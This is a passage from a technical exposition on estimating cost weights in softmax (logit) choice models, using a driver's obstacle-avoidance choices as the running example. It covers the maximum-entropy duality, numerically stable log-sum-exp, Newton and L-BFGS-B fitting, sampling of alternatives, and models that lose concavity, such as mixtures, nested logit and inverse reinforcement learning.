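Attach a multiplier θⱼ to the total of each feature and form the Lagrangian

Σᵢ H(rᵢ) − θ·(Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖφᵢₖ − Σᵢ oᵢ).

1. For fixed θ, the earlier formula for log-sum-exp as a maximum over distributions gives the best rᵢ. It is the softmax distribution with weights θ.
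2. Substituting it gives Σᵢ (θ·oᵢ + log Σₖ exp(−θ·φᵢₖ)), which is −L(θ).
3. For any probabilities that match the totals, the bracket in the Lagrangian is zero. Their entropy is therefore at most −L(θ), whatever θ is.
4. At the θ that maximises L, the softmax probabilities match the totals themselves, so their entropy reaches this limit.

Maximising the log-likelihood is therefore the dual of maximising entropy, and the cost weights are the Lagrange multipliers. In the obstacle example, the distribution 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 has an entropy of 0.950 per encounter, or 9.50 over ten encounters, which equals the negative of the maximum log-likelihood.

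*Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) traces the result to work by Berger and colleagues in 1996. *Constrained Approximate Maximum Entropy Learning of Markov Random Fields* (2012) gives the version for conditional probabilities, which uses one entropy for each situation, as we do here. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the corresponding result for agents whose actions affect the situations they face later. Our entropy problem is convex because the situations are fixed, but theirs is not convex in general.

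The entropy problem has a solution even when no finite weights maximize L. When the data are ten gentle swerves, the only probabilities that match the totals assign probability one to the gentle swerve. Their entropy is zero, and L also approaches zero as the weights grow.

### What maximum entropy justifies

Gleave and Toyer mention a justification for the maximum-entropy distribution based on a game. A forecaster knows only the expected features, and an adversary may pick any true distribution consistent with them. The forecaster's penalty is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Forecasting the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected penalty.

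Because the features match, the fitted probabilities also give the same expected total cost as the driver's choices for any true weights, as long as the true cost is a weighted sum of the model's features. For instance, with true weights of 1 on risk and 5 on effort, both totals are 10 + 5 × 12 = 70. A program that imitates the driver can therefore do as well as the driver by the driver's own standard, even if the fitted weights are wrong.

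Neither argument shows that drivers maximise entropy or that the weights describe their motives. The game assumes that the forecaster knows only the expected features, but the observer has the whole record. If the driver went straight only in the last two encounters, perhaps out of tiredness, the totals and the fitted probabilities would be the same as if those two choices had come earlier.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a more behavioural derivation of the softmax rule. They assume that a person's average reward is within some margin of the best available, and show that softmax has the highest entropy of all choice distributions that meet this condition. A wider margin gives a lower scale β. The derivation explains what β could measure, but it still justifies the rule by maximising entropy, not by observing people.

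Entropy also depends on how the observer divides up the actions. Suppose the observer splits the gentle swerve into two steering angles with the same risk and effort, and the driver takes each three times. The probabilities become 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the best weights fall from (3.30, 2.20) to (1.22, 0.81), even though the driver's behavior hasn't changed. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that when the observer has to guess the set of options, a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward.

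### Computing log-sum-exp safely

Every method below evaluates log Σ exp(−cost(uₖ)) many times, and computing it exactly as written can fail. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the limits. In double precision, the exponential of a number above about 710 is too large to store. The limit is about 89 in single precision and 11 in half precision (fp16). Large costs cause the opposite problem, because in double precision the exponential of a number much below −744 rounds to zero. If all the costs are that large, the program tries to take the logarithm of zero.

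The remedy is to subtract the lowest cost first. If c is the lowest cost, then

log Σₖ exp(−cost(uₖ)) = −c + log(1 + S),

where S is the sum of exp(c − cost(uₖ)) over the other actions. No exponential now exceeds one, and any that round to zero are too small to matter. Adding 800 to every cost in the obstacle example gives 806.59, 805.49 and 806.59. The literal formula fails, but the shifted terms are 1/3, 1 and 1/3, which give the correct probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

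When S is tiny, a computer rounds 1 + S to 1 and so computes log(1 + S) as 0. Most numerical libraries have a function, log1p, that computes log(1 + S) accurately for small S. The accuracy matters for a very consistent chooser, whose log-likelihood is made up of such small terms.

Blanchard and colleagues found that shifting loses almost no accuracy. They recommend computing the probabilities by dividing each shifted exponential by 1 + S. Some software instead subtracts the log-sum-exp from minus the cost and exponentiates the result, which tends to produce larger errors. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) also finds the shifted softmax stable.

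### Gradient ascent

The simplest search repeatedly moves the weights a short way along the gradient:

θ ← θ + (1/Λ)∇L(θ).

If Λ is at least as large as the curvature of L in every direction at all weights, each step raises L by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2Λ), so no step can lower L.

We can compute a suitable Λ from the features alone. The curvature along a unit vector is a sum of variances, one for each situation, and a quantity confined to an interval of width w has variance at most w²/4. If Dᵢ is the largest distance between the feature vectors of two actions in situation i, then Λ = Σᵢ Dᵢ²/4 is large enough. In the obstacle example, going straight and swerving hard are farthest apart, with D² = 2² + 3² = 13, so Λ = 10 × 13/4 = 32.5.

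With M observations, N actions in each and K features, one iteration takes about 2MNK multiplications, half for the costs and half for the expected features. Each iteration takes little computation, but the search can need many of them. At the maximum of the obstacle example, the curvature is 13.4 in the steepest direction and 0.18 along the ridge where both weights grow together. The steep direction requires steps that are far too short for the ridge. Near the maximum, halving the remaining error takes about 125 steps, and bringing the weights from zero to within 0.01 of their best values takes roughly a thousand.

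### Newton's method

Newton's method uses the curvature to choose both the direction and the length of each step. It fits a quadratic function to L at the current weights and moves towards the top of that quadratic. With J as minus the Hessian, one iteration of the damped version that Boyd and colleagues describe, adapted to maximisation, is:

1. Compute the choice probabilities, the gradient g and the matrix J.
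2. Solve JΔ = g for the step Δ.
3. Stop if g·Δ/2, the estimated remaining gap, is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Set t = 1 and halve it until L(θ + tΔ) exceeds L(θ) + 0.1 t g·Δ.
5. Replace θ by θ + tΔ.

Starting from zero weights in the obstacle example, the gradient is (0, 1.33) and J is

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| p | 6.67 | −10 |
| q | −10 | 15.56 |

The first equation, 6.67Δp − 10Δq = 0, gives Δp = 1.5Δq. Substituting this into the second gives 0.556Δq = 1.33, so the step is (3.6, 2.4). The gradient points only towards more weight on effort, but the step raises both weights in the right ratio. The exact maximum is at (3.30, 2.20), and a second step nearly reaches it.

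| Steps | p | q | Estimated gap | Bound for weights from 0 to 10 | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 13.3 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 3.600 | 2.400 | 0.0123 | 0.29 | 0.0122 |
| 2 | 3.292 | 2.195 | 0.0000017 | 0.011 | 0.0000017 |

The gap estimated from the quadratic approximation is much closer to the true gap than the gradient bound is, but only the bound is guaranteed to hold.

The halving in step 4 matters when the search starts far from the maximum. At (9, 6) the predicted choice probabilities are almost all close to 0 or 1, so L is nearly straight and the quadratic peaks much too far away. The full step lands at (−2.27, −1.51) and lowers L from −12.95 to −13.58. Half the step lands at (3.36, 2.24), where L is −9.503, almost the maximum. Without the halving, Newton's method can move away from the maximum even when the function is concave.

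Boyd and colleagues distinguish two phases of Newton's method. Far from the maximum, each iteration raises L by at least a fixed amount. Close to it, the method can take full steps, and the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each iteration. They also point out that linear changes of coordinates don't affect the method, so measuring effort in different units changes the path of gradient ascent but not that of Newton's method.

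Computing J takes about MNK² multiplications. Solving for the step by Cholesky factorisation, which writes J as a product of two triangular matrices, takes another K³/3. For 10,000 choices among 20 actions with 10 features, the gradient takes 4 million multiplications and J takes 20 million, both trivial for a modern computer. With 1,000 features, the gradient takes 400 million and J takes 200 billion. If the rank condition fails, J is singular and step 2 has no unique solution.

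### Non-negative weights

Observers often require weights to be non-negative, since a negative weight on risk would mean that the driver seeks danger. The maximum may then lie on the edge of the allowed region, where the gradient need not be zero. For this case the general optimality condition that Boyd and colleagues give becomes

- ∂L/∂θⱼ = 0 for every weight above zero, and
- ∂L/∂θⱼ ≤ 0 for every weight at zero.

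In other words, L may still be rising in some direction, but only towards negative weights. Because L is concave, any weights that meet these conditions maximize L among all non-negative weights.

Replacing negative weights by zero does not always give the maximum over nonnegative weights. Suppose the driver in the obstacle example goes straight six times, swerves gently twice and swerves hard twice. The unconstrained maximum is at p = −2.20 and q = −1.10, so replacing both weights by zero gives (0, 0), which describes a driver who picks at random. The gradient there is (−4, 5.33), so raising the weight on effort would improve the fit.

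The maximum is at (p, q) = (0, 0.40). With p fixed at zero, the derivative with respect to q is zero when x = exp(−q) satisfies 11x³ + x = 4, which gives x = 0.671 and q = 0.40. The gradient at this point is (−0.47, 0), as the conditions for a maximum require.

| Weights | p | q | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained maximum | −2.20 | −1.10 | −9.50 |
| Negative weights set to zero afterwards | 0 | 0 | −10.99 |
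| Best non-negative weights | 0 | 0.40 | −9.99 |

Setting weights to zero after the fit fails because the best value of one weight depends on the other. In the unconstrained fit, the driver tends to go straight because of an attraction to risk, and swerves hard because the weight on effort is negative. Without the attraction to risk, the best explanation for going straight is that swerving takes effort.

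Setting negative weights to zero after every step of gradient ascent does work, because the search can readjust the other weights after each projection. Pokutta describes this method, projected gradient descent, for minimisation. From (0, 0), the first step with Λ = 32.5 leads to (−0.12, 0.16), which the projection moves to (0, 0.16). After about ten more steps, q is within 0.01 of 0.40.

Requiring non-negative weights also changes the entropy problem, because the expected features can now be less than or equal to the observed totals instead of having to match them. Here the model's expected effort equals the observed total of 8, while its expected risk is 13.5, below the driver's 14.

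### What a weight of exactly zero means

A fitted weight of zero on risk means that, with the other weights at their best values, no positive weight on risk would improve the fit. The driver may be indifferent to risk, but may also enjoy it, or dislike it so slightly that chance determined the sign of the unconstrained estimate. A missing feature could also produce a zero weight, for example if the riskier path is also quicker and the model leaves out time.

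The unconstrained fit helps separate these cases. For the split of 6, 2 and 2, it gives p = −2.20 with a standard error of 2.4, so moderate positive weights remain plausible. The constraint also lowers L by only 0.49, so these ten choices are weak evidence of an attraction to risk.

The usual standard errors don't apply to a weight at its limit, because the estimate can vary in only one direction. If the true weight is zero and the other weights are positive, about half of all long records give an estimate of exactly zero, and the rest give a positive one.

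An estimated weight of zero can also result only from where the search started. If a feature never differs between actions, its weight does not affect L, so a search that starts the weight at zero leaves it there. The observer can detect this by starting the weight at a different value or checking the rank condition.

### Many weights with bounds

For models with many weights, a common choice is L-BFGS-B, which Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, introduced in the 1990s. It needs only L and its gradient. It estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps, usually fewer than ten. Since the algorithm minimises, the observer gives it −L and the gradient "observed minus expected". Each iteration has five parts:

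1. Build a quadratic model of −L from the current gradient and the stored changes.
2. Follow the direction of steepest descent, bending the path wherever a weight reaches a limit, until the quadratic model stops falling.
3. Hold the weights that are at a limit there and minimise the model over the others, cutting the step short if it would break a limit.
4. Search backwards along the resulting step until −L has fallen enough.
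5. Compute the new gradient and store the latest changes in the weights and the gradient.

The stored changes are useful only if the gradient of −L increases along the step, and the algorithm discards those that fail this test. When L is strictly concave, every step passes in exact arithmetic, apart from a small numerical margin.

With m stored steps, the algorithm keeps about 2mK numbers instead of the K² entries of the Hessian, and its own computation per iteration grows roughly in proportion to K. In a choice model, most of the time therefore goes into the 2MNK multiplications for L and its gradient. The algorithm usually needs more iterations than Newton's method, so it has little advantage when there are only a few weights.

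The *L-BFGS-B* software, distributed by Zhu, Byrd and colleagues, accepts only a lower and an upper limit for each weight. A condition that links weights, such as p ≥ q, needs a different solver or a change of unknowns. For example, writing p = q + d with d ≥ 0 keeps the cost linear and turns the condition into a lower limit on d.

### General convex solvers

An observer can also state the problem and leave the choice of method to a general solver. Let Φᵢ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the actions in situation i. The problem is

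minimise Σᵢ [θ·oᵢ + logsumexp(−Φᵢθ)], subject to θ ≥ 0.

Boyd and colleagues describe CVXPY, a Python modelling language that accepts problems in nearly this form. It applies fixed rules to check that each expression is convex and then translates the problem for a solver. The observer has to use the built-in log-sum-exp function. Writing it out as the logarithm of a sum of exponentials fails the check, even though the expression is convex, because the rules can't certify a concave function applied to a convex one as convex.

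Inside the solver, each log-sum-exp can become an extra unknown tᵢ with its own constraint:

minimise Σᵢ (θ·oᵢ + tᵢ), subject to Σₖ exp(−θ·φᵢₖ − tᵢ) ≤ 1 for every i.

At the solution, tᵢ equals the log-sum-exp. This form makes it easy to add other convex restrictions, but the number of unknowns grows with the length of the record. Boyd and colleagues put the practical range of interior-point solvers at tens of thousands of variables, which a long driving record would exceed. Grouping identical situations reduces the number of unknowns, so the ten encounters in the obstacle example need only one extra unknown.

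### When the action set is huge

A person looking for a home may choose among hundreds of thousands of dwellings, and a driver has even more possible paths over several seconds. Summing over every option for each observation may be impossible. McFadden showed in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) that the observer can replace the full action set with a small sample D that includes the chosen action, provided the likelihood accounts for how the observer drew the sample.

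Let π(D | u) be the probability of drawing D when the person has chosen u. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person chose u, given that the observer drew D, is proportional to π(D | u)P(u). The huge denominator of P(u) is the same for every action and cancels, which leaves

P(u | D) = exp(−cost(u) + log π(D | u)) / Σ exp(−cost(uₖ) + log π(D | uₖ)),

with the sum running only over the actions in D. The correction log π(D | u) is a known number that doesn't depend on the weights, so the new log-likelihood is still concave.

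The estimates approach the true weights as the number of observations grows if the softmax model holds for the full action set and the sampling satisfies what McFadden calls positive conditioning. This means that if the observer could draw D after the person chose one of its actions, the observer could also draw D after the person chose any other action in it. If D is equally likely to be drawn whichever of its actions the person chose, a property called uniform conditioning, the correction cancels and the observer can fit an ordinary softmax model to the sample. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) gives an example with ten options. The observer keeps the chosen option and draws two of the other nine at random, so each possible set has probability 1/36 whichever of its members the person chose. Guevara cautions that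 when uniform conditioning fails, fitting the model to a subset of the options generally requires the correction.

Ignoring the correction can produce large errors. Suppose a driver has 900 gentle paths and 100 hard ones, all equally costly, and the observer pairs the chosen path with a random one from the other group. The driver takes a gentle path nine times out of ten because there are more of them. Without the correction, the observer would estimate that gentle paths cost ln 9 ≈ 2.20 units less. The probability of drawing a given pair is 1/100 if the driver took the gentle path and 1/900 if the driver took the hard one, and including these probabilities removes the error. McFadden notes that a separate constant for each group can also absorb it, but that constant then no longer measures the driver's preferences.

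An observer also violates positive conditioning by making a fixed list of plausible paths and adding the driver's actual path whenever it is missing. The enlarged list occurs only when the driver chose the added path, so, given that list, the choice is certain and carries no information about the weights. Treating it as an ordinary choice biases the estimates. An observer using a fixed list should instead leave out choices of paths that are not on it.

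Sampling also loses precision. If all weights are zero and the observer draws d actions uniformly from a very large set, the average variance of a feature within the sample is (d − 1)/d of its variance in the full set, so five actions keep about 80 percent of the information about the weights. The loss is larger when the chosen action has a much lower cost than most others, because random alternatives are then so poor that the choice is predictable. Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, describe the usual response, importance sampling, which draws plausible alternatives more often and needs the correction. They also cite advice to sample at least an eighth of the full set and preferably a quarter, though another study got good results with 5 percent.

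*A Convenient Method for the Estimation of the Multinomial Logit Model* (D'Haultfœuille and Iaria, 2015) measures the accuracy lost by sampling from a denominator that sums over all possible orderings of a person's choices. In the simulation, 1,000 people each made ten choices among five options. Using every ordering took nearly 19 minutes and gave a typical error of 0.07 for a coefficient of −2. Sampling 2,500 orderings took less than two minutes and gave an error of 0.21, while sampling 10,000 took under six minutes and gave an error of 0.10. With eleven choices per person, the full calculation ran out of memory, but the sampled version still worked.

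Sometimes the observer doesn't know the full action set. Guevara proposes replacing it with the options the same person chose on earlier occasions, plus the current choice. If the choice probabilities stay the same on every occasion, the correction cancels as the number of occasions grows, and simulations suggest that five earlier choices may be enough. The method failed in simulations where the features changed between occasions, which rules it out for most driving records, because the distance to the obstacle changes from moment to moment.

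## Models in which concavity is lost

The search methods above work because the features, the scale and the action set are known and the cost is linear in the weights. Many useful models break one of these conditions. The observer can often restore concavity by holding a parameter fixed or changing variables, but for some models no way to do this is known.

### Unknown numbers inside a feature

Jensen and colleagues set two numbers before fitting any weights: the preview time δ and the obstacle's width d. If the observer wants to estimate these as well, the cost becomes

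cost(u) = p exp(−D(u, δ)²/d²) + q g(u),

where D(u, δ) is the distance to the obstacle after the driver has held action u for a time δ. This is linear in p and q but not in δ or d.

Suppose a car would pass an obstacle at 0.3 metres if it went straight and at 0.6 metres if it swerved. Swerving then lowers the risk feature by exp(−0.09/d²) − exp(−0.36/d²), where d is the feature's width. This difference is close to zero when d is very small, because both paths count as safe, and when d is very large, because both count as about equally dangerous. It is largest at d = 0.44 metres, and widths of 0.30 and 0.71 metres give the same difference, 0.35.

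Now suppose p is fixed at 10, the swerve's extra effort costs 2.4, and the driver swerves six times out of eight. When d is either 0.30 or 0.71 metres, the model gives the swerve a probability of 0.75 and the log-likelihood is −4.50. When d is 0.44 metres, the probability is 0.91 and the log-likelihood is −5.40. The log-likelihood therefore has two peaks as a function of d. Encounters at other distances would make one peak higher, but the lower one could remain as a local maximum.

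### Searching over a grid

For any fixed δ and d the features are known numbers, so L is concave in the weights. This suggests a simple method for an unknown preview time:

1. List candidate values, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 seconds and so on.
2. For each value, compute the features and maximise L over the weights.
3. Keep the value with the highest maximum, together with its weights.

Step 2 finds a global maximum for each grid value, so the result is the best combination on the grid. The observer has to try every value because the maxima may rise and fall more than once across the grid.

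Taking the highest log-likelihood that any candidate gives at each setting of the weights doesn't restore concavity, because the maximum of several concave functions need not be concave. Suppose a driver swerves eight times out of ten, and swerving takes one more unit of effort than going straight. Fix the weight on effort at 1 and let p be the weight on risk. With a preview time of 1.2 seconds, swerving lowers risk by 1, so the log-odds of swerving are p − 1. With 0.6 seconds, the car moves only a quarter as far sideways, so let swerving lower risk by 0.25, which makes the log-odds p/4 − 1.

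| p | L with 1.2 s | L with 0.6 s | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.39 | −5.00 | −8.34 | −5.00 |
| 4.20 | −6.80 | −6.78 | −6.78 |
| 9.55 | −17.09 | −5.00 | −5.00 |

Each column for a single preview time has one peak, but the last column has two, so a search that adjusted p and the preview time together could stop at either.

The two peaks are equally high here because data from one kind of encounter cannot separate the effect of the preview time from that of the weight on risk. The same problem arises in the obstacle example, where the two weights can reproduce the observed shares exactly at any preview time that keeps the feature differences independent, so every such preview time gives L = −9.50. Distinguishing between these preview times requires choices from situations with different features. A fitted weight on risk can be interpreted only together with its preview time, since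 in the example halving the preview time quadrupled the weight.

The required grid spacing depends on how quickly the costs change. If moving to the nearest grid value changes no action's cost by more than ε, it changes the log-probability of each choice by at most 2ε, because each of its two terms changes by at most ε. With M observations, the true maximum of the log-likelihood is therefore at most 2Mε above the best value on the grid. This bound requires limits on the weights, since large weights magnify small changes in the features.

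The number of fits multiplies with each extra parameter. Twenty preview times and twenty widths require 400 fits, and a third parameter with twenty values would require 8,000. Grids are therefore practical for one or two parameters inside the features. The usual standard errors at the best grid point treat the preview time as known, which makes the estimated weights look too precise. A simple way to show the uncertainty in the preview time is to report every value whose maximized log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest.

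### Unknown scale

The log-likelihood is not jointly concave in the scale β and the weights p and q, because they enter the cost only through the products βp and βq.

In the obstacle example, the weights (3.30, 2.20) with β = 1 and the weights (1.10, 0.73) with β = 3 give the same probabilities, and both reach the maximum of −9.50. Their midpoint is the weights (2.20, 1.46) with β = 2. There, the products of β and the weights are 4.39 and 2.93, a third too large, and L falls to −9.66. A concave function cannot fall between two equally high points, so L is not jointly concave in the weights and β.

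The remedy is to treat the products as the unknowns. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, do this for choices between two portfolios. They assume that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − ρR,

where μ is its expected return, R is the average of its squared return and ρ measures aversion to risk. With scale β, the log-odds of choosing portfolio A over B are β(Δμ − ρΔR), where Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. This contains the product βρ. Buchanan and Foster therefore fit γ₁ = β and γ₂ = −βρ, which enter linearly, and then compute ρ = −γ₂/γ₁. Here the scale can be estimated because the utility formula fixes the coefficient of expected return at 1.

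A change of unknowns does not always work. In the earlier test of whether two drivers differ only in consistency, the second driver's choices depend on cp and cq, where c is that driver's scale factor. Replacing these products with two free weights would drop the assumption being tested, that the drivers have the same priorities. But for any fixed c the log-likelihood is concave in p and q, so the observer can maximize it at each value of c on a grid and keep the best result.

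### Curved attitudes to risk

A driver might find a doubling of risk more than twice as bad. The model can allow for this by giving risk an exponent, so that the cost contains p × riskᵃ. If a is unknown, the cost is no longer linear in the unknowns. With p positive, the cost is convex in a. This does no harm in the term for the action the driver took, but the costs of the rejected actions can make the log-likelihood non-concave. The observer can try a grid of values for a, or include both risk and risk² as features with their own weights, which keeps the cost linear.

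Economists often use exponents to describe attitudes to gambles. A standard formula gives an amount of money x the utility x^(1−a)/(1−a), or log x when a = 1, where a higher a means more aversion to risk. The value of a gamble is its average utility. In 2018, José Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester identified a problem that arises when this formula is combined with the softmax rule. As Buchanan and Foster describe it, the difference in utility between two options can vanish as risk aversion grows, so the model can't always be used to identify the chooser's attitude to risk.

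For example, suppose someone can take 4 units of money for certain or toss a fair coin for 2 or 8. With the scale set to 20, the model predicts:

| Risk aversion a | Utility of the certain amount minus that of the gamble | Probability of taking the certain amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.19 | 0.035 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.53 |

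The probability of taking the certain amount rises to about 0.79 near a = 1.8 and then falls. The model therefore predicts that an extremely risk-averse person, who should always take the certain amount, chooses at random. For someone who takes it two times out of three, the log-likelihood has two peaks, at a = 1.19 and a = 3. With this scale, no value of a fits a person who takes it nine times out of ten.

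Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by requiring utility to be a linear function of the risk-aversion parameter ρ plus a constant. In their formula, the certain amount has μ = 4 and R = 16, and the gamble has μ = 5 and R = 34. The certain amount's utility minus the gamble's is 18ρ − 1, which increases with ρ, so each choice probability corresponds to one value of ρ at a given scale.

Their formula is equivalent to giving an amount x the utility x − ρx², which falls once x exceeds 1/(2ρ). A person who is indifferent in this example has ρ = 1/18 and would therefore prefer 9 units of money to 10, so the formula is a reasonable approximation only over a limited range of returns.

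### Mixtures of choosers

So far all the choices have come from one set of weights. If a record covers several people whose priorities differ, the observer may assume that the population contains a few types, each with its own weights θₘ and its own share αₘ. This is the discrete version of the mixed logit model. The probability of a choice is

P(u) = Σₘ αₘ Pₘ(u),

where Pₘ is the softmax probability under the weights θₘ. Taking the logarithm no longer separates the formula into a linear term minus a log-sum-exp. Instead, it gives the logarithm of a sum of softmax probabilities.

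The log-likelihood of a mixture model, in which each type has its own weights, is not concave in general. If two types have equal shares, swapping their weights leaves the model unchanged, so (θ₁, θ₂) and (θ₂, θ₁) have the same log-likelihood. Halfway between these points, both types have the same weights, so the model is an ordinary softmax model with one type. If the log-likelihood were concave, this midpoint would fit at least as well as the two ends, and two types could never fit better than one. Concavity therefore fails whenever two types fit the recorded choices better than one.

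Suppose two drivers each meet an obstacle ten times, and one swerves nine times while the other swerves once. Each driver is equally likely to be either of two types and keeps the same type throughout. For each type, let w be the cost of going straight minus the cost of swerving. With w₁ = 2.20 and w₂ = −2.20, the types swerve with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the log-likelihood is −7.89. Swapping the two values gives the same log-likelihood. At the midpoint, w₁ = w₂ = 0, both types swerve half the time and the log-likelihood is −13.86. This is lower than at either endpoint, so the log-likelihood is not concave.

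The gradient is zero at this midpoint, but the midpoint is not a local maximum, which could not happen if the log-likelihood were concave. The example also relies on knowing which choices came from the same driver. If 20 anonymous drivers had each faced this obstacle once and half had swerved, a single type that swerved half the time would have fitted the data perfectly.

Another version of mixed logit lets the weights vary continuously, usually according to a normal distribution whose mean and spread the observer estimates. In the special case where the spread is known, the likelihood is log-concave in the mean, by András Prékopa's theorem that integrating a log-concave function over some of its variables leaves a log-concave function. The theorem generally doesn't guarantee concavity when the spread is also estimated, because each person's weights then equal the mean plus the unknown spread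 times a random number. The usual computation can also lose concavity, because it replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of random draws, which is a discrete mixture.

### Nested logit

Nested logit deals with options that resemble each other, such as two steering angles that both amount to a gentle swerve. The observer puts similar actions into a group, or nest. For an action u in nest B, the probability is the probability of the nest times the probability of the action within it. Let κ be a number between 0 and 1 that describes how independent the noise is within nests, and let

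I_B = log Σ exp(−cost(uₖ)/κ), with the sum running over the actions in B.

The nest has a probability proportional to exp(κI_B), and the action's share within the nest is exp(−cost(u)/κ − I_B). The log-probability of the choice is therefore

log P(u) = −cost(u)/κ − (1 − κ)I_B − log Σ exp(κI_C),

with the last sum running over all nests C. When κ = 1, this is the ordinary softmax rule. As κ approaches zero, two identical actions in one nest count almost as a single option, so splitting the gentle swerve into two angles would no longer change the weights.

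For a fixed κ between 0 and 1, the formula is concave in the weights. The first term is linear. Each I is a log-sum-exp and therefore convex, so the second term is concave. The third term is the negative of a log-sum-exp of convex functions. That log-sum-exp is convex because log-sum-exp is increasing in each argument, so the third term is also concave.

If κ is unknown, this argument fails because the cost is divided by κ. Suppose one of two actions in a nest costs one unit less than the other, and everything outside the nest is too costly to matter. The log-probability of the lower-cost action is −log(1 + exp(−1/κ)), which is −0.127 at κ = 0.5 and −0.313 at κ = 1. At κ = 0.75 it is −0.234, which is below the average of those two values, −0.220, so the log-probability is not concave in κ. A grid search over κ works well when all nests share one κ, but the grid quickly becomes too large when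 several nests each have their own.

### Weights that depend on the options

People's priorities can also change with the options on offer, contrary to Luce's axiom. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) presents two models of such context effects, only one of which has a concave log-likelihood.

In the first, the linear context logit, the weights in a situation are

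θ + Ax̄,

where x̄ is the average feature vector of the available actions and A is a matrix of unknown numbers. Each entry of A states how much the average level of one feature changes the weight on another. In Tomlinson and Benson's restaurant example, a diner choosing among expensive restaurants cares more about the wine list and less about fast service. The weights vary from one situation to the next, but the observer knows x̄, so the cost is linear in θ and A together. In effect, the model is an ordinary softmax model with extra features, each the product of an action's feature and an average. Its log-likelihood is therefore concave, although the odds between two actions can change when a third becomes available.

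The added flexibility requires more varied data. With K features, the model has K² + K unknowns. Tomlinson and Benson prove that identifying them requires at least K + 1 action sets whose average features do not all lie in a lower-dimensional plane. With two features, risk and effort, the model has six unknowns and needs at least three obstacles whose average features do not all lie on one line.

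The first model also assumes that all context effects start from the same base weights θ. Tomlinson and Benson's second model, the decomposed linear context logit, relaxes this assumption by giving each feature its own base weights and context effect. It then mixes the K resulting softmax rules in unknown proportions. The mixture's log-likelihood is not concave, although each rule's would be on its own.

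To fit the mixture, Tomlinson and Benson use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current parameters, compute the probability rₘ that each observed choice came from component m.
2. Holding these probabilities fixed, choose new parameters that maximise the sum of rₘ log(αₘPₘ) over all choices and components.

Step 2 is a concave problem in the weights and context effects, and the new share of each component is simply its average rₘ. The procedure never lowers the log-likelihood, because for any probabilities rₘ

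log Σₘ αₘPₘ ≥ Σₘ rₘ log(αₘPₘ) − Σₘ rₘ log rₘ,

with equality for the rₘ from step 1. This is the earlier formula for log-sum-exp as a maximum over distributions. Step 2 raises the right-hand side or leaves it alone, so the left-hand side can't fall.

EM can still stop at a point other than the global maximum. If both driver types in the earlier example start with w = 0, each driver is equally likely to belong to either type, so step 2 returns w = 0 for both and the estimates never change. Starting from random values avoids this problem, but EM can still stop at a local maximum. Tomlinson and Benson found that EM did better than stochastic gradient descent, a standard general-purpose search method, on 18 of their 22 data sets.

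### Sequences of decisions

So far, each choice has depended on costs the observer can compute without knowing the weights. A driver who plans ahead also considers what choices will be available later and their costs, and those future costs depend on the weights. Economists call models of this kind of planning dynamic discrete choice models, and AI researchers call the corresponding problem inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at closely related equations with the same softmax choice probabilities.

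Let the reward of action a in state s be minus its cost, r(s, a) = −θ·φ(s, a), and suppose the driver makes T decisions. Define

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)], and Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s, a)),

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that may follow, and V is zero after the last decision. Q is the value of taking an action now and continuing from there, and V is the value of being in a state. The softmax rule applied to Q gives

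log πₜ(a|s) = Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s),

where π is the probability of the action. Working backwards from the last decision shows that both Q and V are convex in the weights. The log-probability is thus one convex function minus another, which may be concave, convex or neither.

If transitions are deterministic, so that each action leads to one known state, the convex parts of Q cancel. Each decision then contributes

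log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ).

In the sum over a whole trajectory, the value Vₜ₊₁ appears once with a plus sign and once, at the next decision, with a minus sign. Only the first value remains:

Σₜ log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V₁(s₁).

The rewards are linear in the weights and V₁ is convex, so the log-likelihood is concave. V₁ expands to the log-sum-exp of the total rewards of all possible paths. The driver's whole sequence is therefore a single softmax choice from a very large set of paths, and the original theorem applies. Road maps are a natural case, since each turn leads to a known road. Rawat and Rust describe a study of route choice in Google Maps that used 110 million trips and 360 million parameters.

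The cancellation occurs only when the complete trajectory is recorded. If the record stops early, the value of the last recorded state remains in the log-likelihood with a plus sign and can make it non-concave. Suppose turning right has a total reward of 0, while turning left leads to a second choice between rewards of w and −w. If the observer sees only that the driver turned left, the log-probability is −0.12 at both w = 2 and w = −2 but drops to −0.41 at their midpoint, w = 0, so it is not concave. Because the second choice is unseen, the likelihood is a sum over possible continuations, as in a mixture.

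### Random transitions

When chance affects the next state, Q contains the average value of the possible next states, while the record contains only the state that actually followed. The log-likelihood of a trajectory becomes

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V₁(s₁) − Σₜ (Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]).

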